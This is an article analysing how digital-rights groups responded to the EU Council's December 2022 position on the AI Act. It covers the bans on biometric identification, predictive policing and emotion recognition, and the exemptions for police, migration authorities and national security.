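# Civil society reaction to the EU Council's December 2022 position on the AI Act

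## The Council's 2022 position and the groups that opposed it

The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act) is a European Union law that regulates AI systems according to the risk they pose. On 6 December 2022, while the Act was still a draft, the governments of the 27 member states adopted a joint position on it in the Council of the European Union, where national ministers negotiate and vote on EU legislation. This position, called a general approach, was the text the governments agreed on before negotiating with the European Parliament. Digital-rights and human-rights organisations objected, many of them through European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of such groups. They argued that the governments had weakened the Act's bans, especially the ban on facial recognition in public places, and had exempted police, migration and security authorities from duties that applied to other users of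 AI.

### The route of an EU law

Only the European Commission, the EU's executive, may propose a law of this kind, and it published its proposal for the AI Act on 21 April 2021. The Council and the elected European Parliament then amended the proposal separately. Once each has a position, they negotiate the final text with the Commission in closed meetings called trilogues, and then both vote on it. The Council's general approach was therefore a negotiating mandate with no legal force.

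The Parliament was further behind. EDRi, in *The EU AI Act and fundamental rights*, described a long battle over which committees would lead, which ended in late 2021 with the internal-market and civil-liberties committees sharing the task. In November 2022 those committees did not plan to vote until the first quarter of 2023, according to the Council of the EU's note sending the draft to ministers, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022). That winter the Council's text was nearly finished while the Parliament's was still open, which helps to explain whom campaigners chose to address.

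The proposal sorted AI systems by risk. The civil-society coalition whose November 2021 statement appears in Statewatch's *EU* counted four levels. The highest level covers the practices that Article 5 bans, such as social scoring, in which an authority rates people on their conduct. The second covers high-risk systems, which the Act allows only if they meet requirements for testing, documentation, oversight and registration. Annex III lists many of these by use, under eight headings that include employment, law enforcement and migration. The third level carries little more than transparency duties, such as the requirement that anyone who publishes a deepfake label it. The proposal offered voluntary codes of conduct for everything else.

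The proposal placed most of the high-risk duties on providers, the companies that develop and sell AI systems, and far fewer on "users", its term for the companies or authorities that use them. Providers had to register their high-risk systems in an EU database that was, in principle, open to the public. The coalition pointed out that these entries would not show which police force or welfare office was using a system, or for what.

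### Exception, exemption and exclusion

An authority can escape the Act's rules in three ways. One is an exception, which permits a particular use of a banned practice. For example, the Commission proposed to ban the police from using "real-time" remote biometric identification in publicly accessible spaces, but to let them use it to look for a missing child. This technology recognises people live and at a distance by comparing their faces or other bodily traits with a database.

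An exemption lifts a duty for certain users, but the rest of the Act still applies to them. For example, a police force might not have to register its use of a high-risk system but would still have to keep a human in charge of it. An exclusion removes a whole field from the Act, so under the Council's text, software that an intelligence service uses purely for national security is subject to none of the Act's bans or duties.

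Campaigners used these words interchangeably, and often wrote "exemption" or "carve-out" for all three. The difference matters in practice because an exemption leaves some duties in place, and a person can still complain that the police breached one of them, while an exclusion removes all of the Act's duties.

### How the governments reached their text

Four countries chaired the Council's work in turn, each for six months. Portugal opened the discussions in the spring of 2021. Slovenia then drafted a partial compromise on Articles 1 to 7 and the first three annexes, which contain the definition of AI, the bans and the high-risk list. EDRi recorded that the Slovenian text of November 2021, more than a year before ministers voted, left out AI systems made or used exclusively for national security. France redrafted the remaining articles and presented the first complete text on 17 June 2022.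 It also added a clause that would let police put a high-risk system into service in an emergency and seek authorisation afterwards.

The Czech presidency held a policy debate on 5 July 2022 and produced three more drafts before the final one. On 18 November the member states' ambassadors to the EU, meeting as Coreper, agreed unanimously to send the final draft to ministers unchanged. The telecommunications ministers adopted it on 6 December.

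The governments backed the text unanimously, but some did so reluctantly. The Council of the EU's *Statement by Germany* (2022), a declaration for the minutes, records that the German government supported the text but saw "some need for improvements". It refers to written comments Germany had sent on 8 November but does not repeat them. ALLAI, a Dutch organisation that works on responsible AI, observed that a notable number of governments seemed to accept the text only "in the spirit of compromise".

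In the Council of the EU's press release that day, *Council of EU* (2022), Ivan Bartoš, the Czech deputy prime minister who led the ministers' negotiations, described the outcome as a "delicate balance" between the uptake of AI and respect for citizens' fundamental rights. Many of the ministers' changes had little to do with policing, such as lower caps on fines for small companies and start-ups, and permission for developers to test AI systems in real-world conditions under certain safeguards. The ministers also added rules for general-purpose AI systems, which can serve many purposes. Some of the high-risk requirements would apply to these systems, but only after the Commission had specified how in a later legal act, on which the member states would keep the final say. *Council of the EU Proposes Amendments to Draft AI Act* (2022), from the law firm behind WSGR Data Advisor, describes the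 result as broadly more business-friendly than the Commission's proposal.

Two general changes matter to the groups' case because they determine how much AI the Act reaches. The Council narrowed the definition of an AI system to systems built with machine learning or "logic- and knowledge-based" methods, in order to separate AI from simpler software. It also changed how the Act treats the uses listed in Annex III. The Commission had classed every system with a listed use as high-risk, but the Council exempted those whose output is "purely accessory" to the decision at hand. For example, a tool that only reformats job applications for a recruiter might be exempt, while one that ranks the applicants would not. The Council said it wanted to avoid including systems unlikely to cause serious violations of fundamental rights or other significant risks.

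### The groups' demands before the vote

Organised criticism began a year before the general approach and first targeted the Commission. On 30 November 2021, according to Computer Weekly, a coalition coordinated by EDRi published a statement with nine goals. The signatories asked for wider bans, duties on users as well as providers, and rights that affected people could enforce. They also wanted accessibility for people with disabilities, disclosure of the energy and resources that AI consumes, and limits on the power of private standards bodies to settle political questions.

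Sources give different numbers of signatories. The statement lists 114, while Statewatch and the European Disability Forum, in *Civil society and EDF call on the EU to put fundamental rights* (2021), announced 115. EDRi's *Civil society calls on the EU to put fundamental rights first* (2021) lists EDRi "and 119" others, and EDRi later wrote of 123. Late signatures explain most of the difference. For example, Human Rights Watch appears in EDRi's list but not in the one Statewatch printed on the day of the launch. The difference between 114 and 115 may just be due to a last-minute addition or a miscount.

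An open letter of 17 October 2022, published by Amnesty International as *Ensure fundamental rights protections in the Council position on the AI Act* (2022), deals most fully with the Council's own drafting. Eleven organisations addressed it to Bartoš and the other ministers: Access Now, AlgorithmWatch, Amnesty Tech, EDRi, the European Disability Forum, the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, Fair Trials, Homo Digitalis, the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, the Panoptykon Foundation and PICUM, a platform for cooperation on undocumented migrants. The letter has two parts, and the division matters when judging the Council because only the second part concerns things that the governments had changed for the worse.

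In the first part the signatories listed protections that the Council had yet to add:

- **Rights and redress.** People should be able to obtain a clear explanation of decisions taken with the help of AI, to refuse subjection to systems that break the Act, and to seek a remedy against the user or the national authority. Public-interest organisations should be able to lodge complaints.
- **Duties on users.** Every user of a high-risk system should register that use in the EU database, and public authorities should register all their uses of AI, whatever the risk. Before using a high-risk system, the user should also carry out and publish a fundamental rights impact assessment, a written account of whose rights the system may affect and how.
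- **Participation.** Civil society should have a real part in standard-setting, in enforcement and in revisions of the high-risk list.
- **Accessibility.** Binding requirements for people with disabilities should cover all AI systems, in place of voluntary codes.
- **Wider bans.** Remote biometric identification should be illegal for everyone, without exceptions, both live and on recordings. The signatories also wanted bans on predictive policing (the use of AI to forecast who will offend or where crime will occur), on emotion recognition, and on biometric systems that sort people by protected characteristics or track and judge them in public places. In migration, the bans should cover the profiling of individuals, AI lie detectors and forecasts used to stop people from moving.

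In the second part, the signatories opposed the drafts' exclusion of national security and the exemptions from transparency for police and migration authorities. They asked the ministers to restore a requirement that national enforcement bodies keep enough permanent staff with expertise in fundamental rights. They also rejected both general changes to the Act's reach.

On the definition, they feared that simple systems with serious effects would fall outside the Act. Their example was SyRI, a Dutch system that used a spreadsheet and a script to draw up risk profiles of people. The fear was reasonable, but exclusion was less certain than the letter suggests, because hand-written rules might still count as a "logic- and knowledge-based" method. Their objection to the "purely accessory" test was stronger. Providers would have to decide whether a system's output would really sway a decision before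 anyone had used the system, and they would have a commercial interest in concluding that it would not. The ministers kept the test. In January 2023 the German trade union confederation (DGB) made much the same argument about workplaces. DGB's *Is the EU AI Regulation being rendered ineffective?* (2023) argues that a provider cannot know every context in which an employer will use its product.

The letter's signatories cited the second compromise text, which was the first that the Czech presidency had drafted. Officials had already discussed a third in September, and according to AlgorithmWatch, another followed on 19 October. The signatories' objections therefore apply to the general approach only where it kept the wording they disputed.

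On several points the governments had moved towards the groups' position. They extended the ban on social scoring to private companies, as the coalition had requested in 2021. They also extended the ban on exploiting vulnerabilities to cover people made vulnerable by their social or economic situation, and added life and health insurance to the high-risk list. Certain public authorities would have to register as users of high-risk systems. Any "natural or legal person" with reason to suspect an infringement could complain to the supervising authority. This partly met the demand for complaints by public-interest groups, since most campaigning organisations are legal persons. The Council's list of its main changes includes neither the fundamental rights impact assessment nor the right to an explanation.

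Three weeks after the letter to Bartoš, on 8 November, AlgorithmWatch wrote to the German government on behalf of 24 organisations. *Biometric Surveillance in Publicly Accessible Spaces* (AlgorithmWatch, 2022) called on the governing parties to keep the promise in their 2021 coalition treaty to rule out biometric identification in public spaces through EU law, and named four gaps in the Council's version of the ban. The letter came late, as officials held their last discussion of the fourth compromise text, the third from the Czech presidency, on the same day, and the ambassadors agreed on the final version ten days later.

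### December 2022

EDRi helped lead a joint statement on the day of the vote, but the statement was not about the general approach. EDRi drafted the text with Access Now, PICUM and the Refugee Law Lab. EDRi's *Civil society calls for the EU AI act to better protect people* (2022), dated 6 December 2022, reports support from 195 organisations and individuals. An earlier list, in European Civic Forum's *Joint Statement* (2022), has 163 organisations and 29 individuals. The list in Access Now's *Joint statement* has 165 organisations and 30 individuals, which matches EDRi's total.

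The signatories made four demands about people on the move. They called for bans on AI that profiles migrants or forecasts migration in order to stop it, on emotion recognition and biometric categorisation, and on remote biometric identification at borders and around detention facilities. They wanted border surveillance, mobile fingerprint scanners and migration forecasts not covered by the ban added to the high-risk list. They asked that the Act apply to the EU's large migration databases, such as Eurodac, which holds data on asylum applicants. Article 83 of the proposal largely excluded these databases. Finally, they demanded impact assessments, registration and means of redress.

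Throughout, the groups criticised the Commission's "original proposal" and looked to the Parliament, which had yet to vote. Only one sentence, which warned against transparency "carve-outs" for law enforcement and migration, concerned something the Council had done, and it did not mention the Council's text.

No joint statement on the general approach itself is known from December 2022. The Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #19* (2022), which covered 29 November to 12 December, reported the Council's vote and the migration statement, but no collective response to the vote. EDRi's *Civil society statement* (2023), in which 16 organisations appealed to the Council, could be confused with such a response because of its dates. It was published on 29 November 2023, ahead of a trilogue on 6 December 2023, exactly a year after the general approach. The criticism of the 2022 text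 comes from the October letter, the November letter to Berlin and the responses of individual organisations and politicians.

As the ministers met, AlgorithmWatch responded with a commentary, *EU* (2022), which survives in long extracts. The organisation argued that the draft contained so many limits and exceptions that it would enable biometric identification in public rather than prohibit it. It put much of the blame on the German government. Unnamed sources in the government and parliament had told AlgorithmWatch that the interior ministry was behind demands for weaker restrictions on biometric identification and more exemptions for police and migration authorities. However, heise online's *AI Regulation*, a news report on the vote, counted the German government among those who had called for a general ban on biometric mass surveillance. Germany's declaration for the minutes does not show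 which account is right, because it does not name the improvements the government wanted.

Patrick Breyer, a German Pirate Party member of the European Parliament, used the harshest language. In his press release *AI Act*, he warned of a "dystopian future of biometric mass surveillance" and argued that so many suspects and victims are being sought at any time that the exceptions would justify permanent scanning. This argument does not depend on how well the technology works. He also asserted, without citing evidence, that up to 99% of matches are false and that live facial recognition has never prevented a terrorist attack.

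The European Consumer Organisation (BEUC) complained that the ministers had done nothing about businesses using facial recognition in public areas and had weakened the rules on what counts as high-risk, according to iTnews Asia's *EU position on AI rules draws criticism from lawmaker, consumer group*.

Press coverage soon grouped the separate criticisms together. Biometric Update's *EU countries agree to common position on biometrics in AI Act* quoted Refugees International alongside BEUC and AlgorithmWatch, as another group unhappy with the Council. The quoted sentence, about a "dystopian scenario" at the borders, comes word for word from the migration statement, which Refugees International had signed.

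Industry was more satisfied, but not fully. According to heise online, the German IT association Bitkom saw decisive improvements on the Commission's proposal but still feared that too strong a focus on risk would slow the development of AI in Europe. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, argued in the same fortnight that the draft Act would class ordinary products such as smartphones as high-risk even when their AI had no bearing on safety. It wanted changes to Article 6, which contains the "purely accessory" test. The October signatories had asked the ministers to restore the Commission's wording of that article.

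## The dispute over banned uses of AI

The Commission proposed four bans in Article 5, and the Council kept them all. They cover manipulation by techniques that people cannot consciously perceive, exploitation of vulnerable people, social scoring, and police use of live remote biometric identification in public places. The Council widened the first three bans but loosened the one on live identification. It added no new bans, although civil society groups had asked for several, including bans on predictive policing and emotion recognition.

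### The bans that ministers widened

The European Commission's proposal, published with its *Explanatory Memorandum*, would have banned social scoring only by public authorities or on their behalf, and only where the score measured a person's "trustworthiness". The Council deleted both limits. Under its text, a letting agency, for example, could not use AI to score applicants on their social media behaviour and reject the low scorers. The ban still applies only if the score leads to unfavourable treatment that is unrelated to the setting the data came from or out of proportion to the behaviour.

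Both deletions match requests in *An EU Artificial Intelligence Act for Fundamental Rights*, the coalition's statement of 30 November 2021. The statement cannot have prompted the extension to private bodies, because the Council of the EU first made that change in a Slovenian draft dated 29 November, though EDRi pointed out that it had called for the change.

The coalition also wanted to remove the condition that the scoring take place "over a certain period of time", but the ministers kept it. EDRi questioned whether the wider ban would reach the harmful systems used in welfare. It probably would not have reached most of them, because the Council's recital 17 (a numbered paragraph explaining the law's articles) protects lawful evaluations made for a specific purpose, and Annex III treats AI that decides who is entitled to benefits as high-risk rather than prohibited.

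The Commission's proposed ban on exploitation protected people who were vulnerable because of their age or a physical or mental disability. The Council added "a specific social or economic situation", and its recital 16 gives people in extreme poverty and ethnic or religious minorities as examples. The coalition had asked for a longer list of protected characteristics that included gender, sexual orientation, health and migration status.

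The ministers also made the bans on manipulation and exploitation easier to enforce. The Commission's wording covered only systems deployed "in order to" distort a person's behaviour, while the Council's also covered systems that had this effect. However, both versions required actual or likely physical or psychological harm. The coalition wanted to delete this requirement because it regarded the loss of autonomy as a harm in itself. For example, the Council's text treated people already in debt as vulnerable, but it would ban a lender from using AI to push loans on them only if this was likely to damage their physical or mental health. Recital 16 left purely financial losses to consumer law.

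### The exceptions for police

The ban on live identification differs in that it applies only to law enforcement and has exceptions. The two versions compare as follows.

| | Commission, April 2021 | Council, December 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Victims | Targeted search for specific potential victims of crime, including missing children | Targeted search for specific potential victims of crime |
| Threats | A specific, substantial and imminent threat to life or physical safety | A specific and substantial threat to life, physical safety, health or critical infrastructure |
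| Terrorism | Prevention of a terrorist attack (the wording leaves open whether it must be imminent) | Prevention of terrorist attacks |
| Suspects | Detecting, locating, identifying or prosecuting a perpetrator or suspect of one of 32 listed offences, if the maximum sentence is at least three years | Locating or identifying a person in order to investigate, prosecute or enforce a penalty for the same offences, or for other specific offences with a maximum sentence of at least five years |
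| Urgent cases | Police may start without authorisation and request it during or after the use | Police may start without authorisation but must request it during the use, and stop at once if refused |

Removing "missing children" probably changes nothing, since recital 19 still mentions them. Removing "imminent" matters more, because the word limited the exception for threats to emergencies. Without it, police could seek permission to scan a public square because of a danger expected weeks later. The Council also added critical infrastructure, so the danger could be to a power supply or a data network.

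The 32 offences come from the EU law on the European arrest warrant and range from terrorism and murder to fraud and corruption. Ceraulo and Reis (2023), in *CDT Europe's AI Bulletin*, a newsletter of the Center for Democracy and Technology's European office, wrote that the Council had added "all offences carrying a sentence of at least 5 years". This overstates the change because the clause covers only "specific" offences, which each country must name in its own law. It also understates the change because the five years refer to the maximum sentence, so the clause can include offences for which courts usually impose far less. Article 5 does not limit how many offences a country may name.

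The Council also replaced "perpetrator or suspect" with "natural person". Read literally, this would let police search for a witness. However, recital 19 still refers only to perpetrators and suspects, omits the five-year clause, and describes the exceptions as "narrowly defined".

The table shows that ministers tightened the rule on urgent cases but allowed police to use live identification against more threats and to investigate more offences. These changes go beyond clarification, although the Council of the EU told ministers that its text "clarifies" the purposes for which police may use live identification, and Pingen (2023), in *Council's Common Position on Artificial Intelligence Act*, used the same word.

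### Borders, prisons and identity checks

The ban applies only in "publicly accessible spaces", and under the Council's recital 9 these should not include prisons or border control areas. The Commission's version of the recital had no such sentence. Ceraulo and Reis described this as a change to the definition, but the definition in Article 3 mentions neither place. This matters because a recital can guide how courts read an article but cannot override it.

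The sentence in recital 9 makes little difference for prisons, because the public cannot simply walk into one, but it could make a large difference at borders. Article 3 covers any place open to "an undetermined number of natural persons", whatever the conditions of entry, and recital 9 counts a place as public if anyone can enter by buying a ticket. An airport passport hall arguably fits that description, so a court might have found that the recital conflicted with the article. If the recital prevailed, border police could scan everyone in the hall without the authorisation that Article 5 requires. The system would still be high-risk, and the ban would still apply in the airport's shops and check-in areas.

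heise online reported a further exception, for people who refuse to identify themselves or cannot do so. Article 5 contains no such exception. The passage is in recital 19, which concerns identity checks "in the presence of the person", and it would let officers consult information systems without prior authorisation under the Act. An officer who had stopped someone could run that person's photograph through a database, for example. This is much narrower than permission to scan a crowd for people who have refused to give their names. The recital was still useful to the police, because the Council defined remote biometric identification partly by the lack of a person's "active involvement", and someone who refuses to cooperate might otherwise have fitted that description.

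### Whether the exceptions swallow the ban

The argument that the ban was not really a ban began with the Commission's proposal. In May 2021, European Law Blog's *Pre-Market Requirements, Prior Authorisation and Lex Specialis* (2021) described a heated debate between supporters of a total ban on facial recognition, including the Reclaim Your Face campaign and the Greens, and those who wanted to allow it for public security under strict safeguards. In August, the legal scholar Ni Loideain (2021) argued that the proposal contained no ban on police use of live facial recognition, because it allowed such use for broadly defined objectives.

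AlgorithmWatch drew the same conclusion about the ministers' text, and its argument can be set out as three premises:

1. The exceptions are so numerous and broad that the ban works as a permission.
2. A camera system installed for rare cases scans everyone who passes.
3. The ban does not apply to recordings, or to private companies and public bodies other than the police.

AlgorithmWatch itself stated the premises about exceptions, recordings and other users. The premise about scanning everyone underlies the groups' wider campaign against biometric mass surveillance.

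Police may use live identification in public spaces only if their country has passed a law allowing it. Article 5 does not itself authorise any scan, so the claim that the ban works as a permission is literally wrong. Even under such a law, each use must be strictly necessary for one of the listed purposes and respect limits on time, place and the people sought. Except in urgent cases, a court or an independent authority must approve the use in advance, on the basis of "objective evidence or clear indications" that it is necessary and proportionate.

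The claim is stronger as a prediction about countries that want to use the technology widely. Article 5 does not limit how long an authorisation can last or how many people can be sought, and it does not bar renewals. Patrick Breyer's warning of permanent scanning could therefore come true. A judge who took "strictly necessary" seriously would refuse a rolling authorisation for a whole city, but a more lenient judge could grant one. The Commission's text had the same weakness, and the Council made it worse by giving national legislators more offences to choose from and letting judges accept more kinds of threat as grounds for authorisation.

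Live identification does scan everyone, and the ministers accepted this. They added a sentence to recital 8 saying that these systems typically scan many people at once, and kept the Commission's warning in recital 18 that live use may "evoke a feeling of constant surveillance" and discourage people from assembling. The conditions in Article 5 can limit whom the police look for, but the system still has to examine the face of everyone in view. Article 5 bans only the use of live identification, while its other three bans also cover sale and installation. A city could therefore buy and install the equipment before any exception applied. The coalition had asked for a ban on marketing systems that buyers would foreseeably use in prohibited ways.

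It is also true that the ban does not cover identification from recordings or by users other than the police, but this gap was already in the Commission's proposal, and the Council did not close it. These uses are still regulated. Both texts classify live identification and "post" identification, which uses recordings, as high-risk. EU data protection law also already prohibits companies from identifying people by their biometric data unless an exception in that law applies. The Council expressly extended the ban to contractors who work for the police, which also lets them use the ban's exceptions. It weakened one safeguard by moving the rule against evading the ban through short delays from the definition of "real-time" to a recital.

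In *Artificial Intelligence* (2021), a Council of the EU discussion paper for ministers, the Portuguese presidency questioned whether a ban on police use was proportionate when others could use the technology under data protection law. The groups instead concluded from this inconsistency that the ban should cover everyone.

### One suspect in a railway station

Suppose police are looking for a man who has burgled several houses, alone and unarmed, and they expect him to pass through a busy railway station. They want to run live facial recognition on the station's cameras. Burglary of this kind is not among the 32 listed offences, but national law punishes it with up to six years in prison.

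The Commission's text would bar this search, but the Council's would allow it if the country had put burglary on its own list and a judge agreed that the search was strictly necessary at that station during those hours. If a tip-off gave the police only twenty minutes' notice, they could switch the system on first and apply for authorisation while it ran. If the man were wanted for murder, both texts would allow the search under these conditions.

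The ban the groups wanted would rule out the search for either the burglar or the murderer. It would also stop the police from running facial recognition on the station's recordings afterwards. Officers could still watch the footage themselves, circulate a photograph or wait on the platform, but they might miss the man. Supporting the ban means accepting that risk to protect everyone else in the station.

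Many other people may be affected. In a hypothetical case where 50,000 people pass through that day and the system wrongly matches one in every 10,000, it would flag five innocent people, whether or not the suspect appears. The European Commission's Article 14 required at least two people to confirm a match before anyone acted on it. The Council kept this rule but let national or EU law waive it for police and migration authorities where it would be "disproportionate". In a country with such a waiver, one officer could decide whether to stop each of the five.

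### Predictive policing and emotion recognition

In its 2021 statement, the coalition called for a ban on police and criminal justice authorities using AI to predict crimes, whether through forecasts, profiles or risk assessments. It also wanted to ban systems that claim to infer people's emotions from their bodies or behaviour. EDRi later made an exception for legitimate health uses.

The Council allowed both predictive policing and emotion recognition but classed many of these systems as high-risk. The high-risk list includes police AI that assesses whether a person will offend or reoffend, or that predicts offences from profiles, personality traits or the past criminal behaviour of individuals or groups. It also includes lie detectors and emotion detection used by police and migration authorities. But the Council removed "crime analytics" from the list, and a tool that forecasts burglaries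 street by street, without profiling anyone, does not clearly fit any remaining entry. Emotion recognition in a shop would not be on the list, although the shop would have to tell customers about it.

The statement refers to "consistent documentation" that AI harms marginalised groups, such as racialised people and migrants, but gives no studies or figures on either practice. Its case for the two bans therefore rests on argument. The best-known argument against predictive policing is that crime records partly reflect where police patrol. For example, two districts might each have 100 drug offences, but police might record 40 in the one they patrol heavily and only 20 in the other. A system trained on these records would forecast twice as much crime in the heavily patrolled district. Police would then patrol it even more and record more offences there. Tests against recorded crime may not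 reveal the error, because the new records would seem to confirm the forecast.

The ministers accepted in Recital 38 that poorly trained or badly tested police AI may "single out people in a discriminatory or otherwise incorrect or unjust manner". They responded by regulating the systems, with requirements for representative data, checks for bias and human oversight. Article 15 also addresses feedback loops, but only in systems that continue to learn after they go on sale. For other systems, protection depends mainly on the quality of the training data, which is hard to improve when the only available records reflect where police have chosen to look.

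A more basic objection to emotion recognition is that a face or voice may not reliably reveal what a person feels. If so, more representative data might spread the errors evenly across ethnic groups, but it would not turn a nervous expression into evidence of lying. The high-risk rules could require a provider to declare how accurate its system is, but they would not settle whether a border guard should rely on it at all. The ministers left that question partly to other laws. Under Recital 41, high-risk status does not make a lie detector or emotion detector lawful if another EU or national law forbids it.

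The Portuguese presidency's paper of May 2021, eighteen months before the general approach, gives the governments' fullest case for keeping such tools. The presidency argued that police needed modern tools because criminals "do not follow any type of restrictions". It feared that even classifying tools as high-risk, let alone banning them, could discourage companies from developing them for the police, and it warned against limiting a technology before anyone understood the effects of the limits. It also objected that the same application could be high-risk when police used it but not when a company did.

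The presidency called for a "strictly evidence - and information - based approach", but the paper gives no figures on crimes prevented by predictive tools or lies detected by emotion recognition. Recital 38 also answers the paper's objection about unequal treatment, because it justifies stricter rules for police by their power over the people they assess. A wrong police forecast may lead to an arrest, a more serious harm than the discount someone might lose through a retailer's wrong forecast.

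## The exemptions for police, migration authorities and national security

The Council's general approach kept police and migration authorities under the Act but exempted them from several duties that other public authorities would have. Ministers also excluded national security, defence and military activities from the Act altogether.

### Duties lifted for police and migration authorities

Campaigners usually named police and migration authorities together, but only one of the Council's four main exemptions, the one from registration, covers both.

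| Duty | Police | Migration, asylum and border authorities |
|---|---|---|
| Register in the EU database before using a high-risk system (Articles 29(5a) and 51(2)) | Exempt | Exempt |
| Warn the provider about risks and serious incidents (Article 29(4)) | Exempt as regards "sensitive operational data" | Not exempt |
| Test a system on people only with their consent (Article 54a(4)(j)) | Exempt if asking for consent would prevent the test | Not exempt |
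| Wait for a conformity assessment or an official authorisation before using a system (Article 47) | Exempt in urgent cases | Not exempt |

The police and migration categories can overlap, because Article 3 defines a law enforcement authority by its power to prevent or investigate crime. A border force that investigates people-smuggling would probably count as a law enforcement authority for that work.

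The broadest exemption is from registration. Under the Council of the EU's text, most public authorities, such as a welfare office that uses AI to decide benefit claims, must register before using a high-risk system listed in Annex III, and may not use one that is missing from the database. Police and migration authorities are exempt from both rules, so a police force could use AI to predict reoffending without appearing in the database. Under Article 51(1), providers also need not register biometric, policing and migration systems made for these authorities. AlgorithmWatch pointed out that the Commission's draft would have put every high-risk system on the market into the database. The Council therefore demanded more openness than the Commission from most public bodies, but less from police and migration authorities.

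The exemption for users depends on which authority is using the system, regardless of the purpose. A police force that used AI to rank applicants for office jobs would not have to register that use, even though it has nothing to do with investigations.

The ministers protected "sensitive operational data" in six provisions but did not define the term, so police would have to decide for themselves what it covers, at least until a supervisor or a court disagreed. The protection matters most in Article 29(4). If a high-risk system causes a serious incident, such as a breach of someone's fundamental rights, the user must inform the provider. The provider then has at most 15 days to report the incident to the market surveillance authority (the national body that enforces the Act), which must then alert the country's fundamental-rights bodies. If the police withhold the details, the provider and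 these public bodies may not learn enough to act. The provider may also be unable to reproduce the fault, in which case its other customers will go on using faulty software.

Police would still have to report risks and incidents to providers and stop using the system, and could withhold only the sensitive data. Ceraulo and Reis therefore overstated the exemption when they wrote that police would not have to inform providers at all. The other five provisions limit what companies collect about a system after its sale, what authorities publish about supervised trials, and what national authorities share with each other and the Commission. Three of the five also protect migration authorities' data.

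Article 54a lets companies test high-risk systems on real people outside the laboratory for up to twelve months before selling them, normally with informed consent. A police test can go ahead without consent if asking for it would make the test impossible, as long as neither the test nor its outcome has a "negative effect" on the people involved. Suppose a company tests software that predicts reoffending on the files of people awaiting trial. The officers in charge of those cases would have to ignore any unfavourable prediction. The people awaiting trial would not know about the test, so they could not check that the officers did this, or withdraw. Their protection would depend on the market surveillance authority, which has 30 days to object to a test plan and can stop a test later.

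Finally, police can use a system in an emergency before anyone has confirmed that it meets the Act's requirements. Providers normally show this through a conformity assessment, but Article 47(1) lets the market surveillance authority approve a system before the assessment is complete, for exceptional reasons such as public security. Under Article 47(1a), police and civil protection authorities may use a system without this approval and request it during or after use. If the authority refuses, they must stop at once and discard all results. That may come too late for someone officers have already arrested because of a result, and the article does not specify what happens to evidence they found that way. Ceraulo and Reis complained that police could act "without judicial authorisation", which is true but misleading, because the ordinary procedure does not involve a judge either.

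Police would still need trained staff to oversee a high-risk system and would have to keep its logs for at least six months. Under Article 64(3), bodies that enforce fundamental rights could demand the system's documentation. However, each government could assign market surveillance to the authority that already supervises its police, and could decide whether public authorities should face fines.

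Besides crime analytics, the ministers removed two other security uses from the high-risk list: software that police use to detect deepfakes, and software that checks whether travel documents are genuine. These uses would be exempt from every high-risk duty, including human oversight, although a wrong result from a document checker could leave a traveller accused of carrying a false passport.

### Secrecy and the people affected

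AlgorithmWatch argued that standards should be particularly high in policing and migration because the people affected "have less means to defend themselves" and often already face discrimination. Statewatch's *Cop out* supports the point about discrimination by citing a 2018 study of criminal justice in 12 EU countries, which found ethnic, racial and national disparities in at least some stages. That evidence concerns policing in general and does not show what a public register would change.

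Registration would help people find out that AI was used in their case, which they need to know to complain about it. Suppose an immigration authority uses AI to help assess asylum claims, and the system wrongly marks a woman's account as unreliable. Article 63(11) gives her the right to complain. But the exemption lets the authority leave the system unregistered, and the Council's text gives her no right to an explanation, so she and her lawyer may never learn that AI was involved.

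In two sentences of the note that accompanied the text, the governments said they wanted "appropriate" flexibility for police use of high-risk systems and respect for the confidentiality of sensitive operational data. They did not explain there how the database would reveal such data. An entry would name an authority and a product. Article 60(4) keeps personal data out of the database, apart from the details needed for registration, so nobody could learn from it whom the police were looking for.

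An entry in the EU database could still help criminals in some cases. If a gang knew which face-recognition product a police force had bought, it could look up the product's weaknesses and dress to exploit them. The ministers also exempted software that predicts reoffending, although the argument for secrecy is much weaker there because a burglar gains little from knowing that such software exists.

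A register closed to the public would almost completely resolve the governments' concern, and the ministers had already designed one. Under Article 60(5a), companies that test high-risk systems in real-world conditions enter them in a part of the database that only market surveillance authorities and the Commission can read, unless the company agrees to publication. The ministers exempted police and migration systems even from this closed part. The wish to keep information from the public cannot explain that decision, but governments may also have worried about leaks or about giving the Commission a list of the tools their police forces use.

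A closed register would only partly meet the groups' objection. Supervisors could see which forces used the same faulty product and inspect them without waiting for a complaint, but the woman in the asylum case would still learn nothing from it, and neither would journalists or the organisations that might take up her case. Adding a duty to tell people when AI had contributed to a decision about them would meet more of the objection, and authorities could delay the notice where it would warn a suspect. The final Act adopted a closed section of the register for these authorities' systems.

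### The exclusion of national security

The Commission had proposed to exclude only AI systems developed or used exclusively for military purposes, and the Slovenian draft of November 2021 added those developed or used exclusively for national security. The ministers dropped the word "exclusively" in the general approach. Article 2(3) excludes any system "if and insofar" as it is sold or used for military, defence or national security activities, "regardless of the type of entity" carrying them out.

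The exclusion therefore depends on the purpose of each use. Under Recital -12a, an ordinary police product falls outside the Act when used for national security, and a military system falls under the Act when used for policing, even temporarily. The exclusion covers private companies working for an intelligence service as well as the service itself.

The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL), which had signed the letter to Ivan Bartoš, had opposed the exclusion since the Slovenian draft. ECNL's *EU AI Act needs clear safeguards for AI systems* (2022), which EDRi, Access Now, AlgorithmWatch and others endorsed that March, warned that governments could revive banned systems by declaring that they served national security. It also argued that developers cannot tell in advance whether a customer will use a system to investigate a drug gang or a bomb threat. ECNL wanted the reference to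 national security deleted and "military purposes" defined more clearly.

Its main example was Pegasus, spyware that the Israeli company NSO Group developed for national security and that governments also used in criminal investigations and against ministers, journalists and protesters. The example shows how a security tool can spread to other uses, but it fits the Slovenian draft better than the general approach. Under recital -12a, the Act would apply to such a tool if it counted as an AI system and was used in a criminal investigation. The recital would not protect a journalist whom a government had labelled a threat to national security.

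### Article 4(2) and the case law

The governments based the exclusion on Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union, under which national security "remains the sole responsibility of each Member State". Recital -12a adds that intelligence work has its own operational needs and national rules, and that international law is the better framework for military AI.

In October 2022, ECNL published a legal opinion by Douwe Korff, an emeritus professor of international law at London Metropolitan University. Korff objected that legislators meant to exclude AI from regulation in the contexts where it arguably threatens fundamental rights most, including cross-border law enforcement. Article 2(4) of the Council's text excludes foreign authorities and international organisations that use AI under law-enforcement agreements with the EU or its member states. ECNL's central legal claim is that a blanket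 exclusion of national security goes further than the EU treaties and Court of Justice case law allow.

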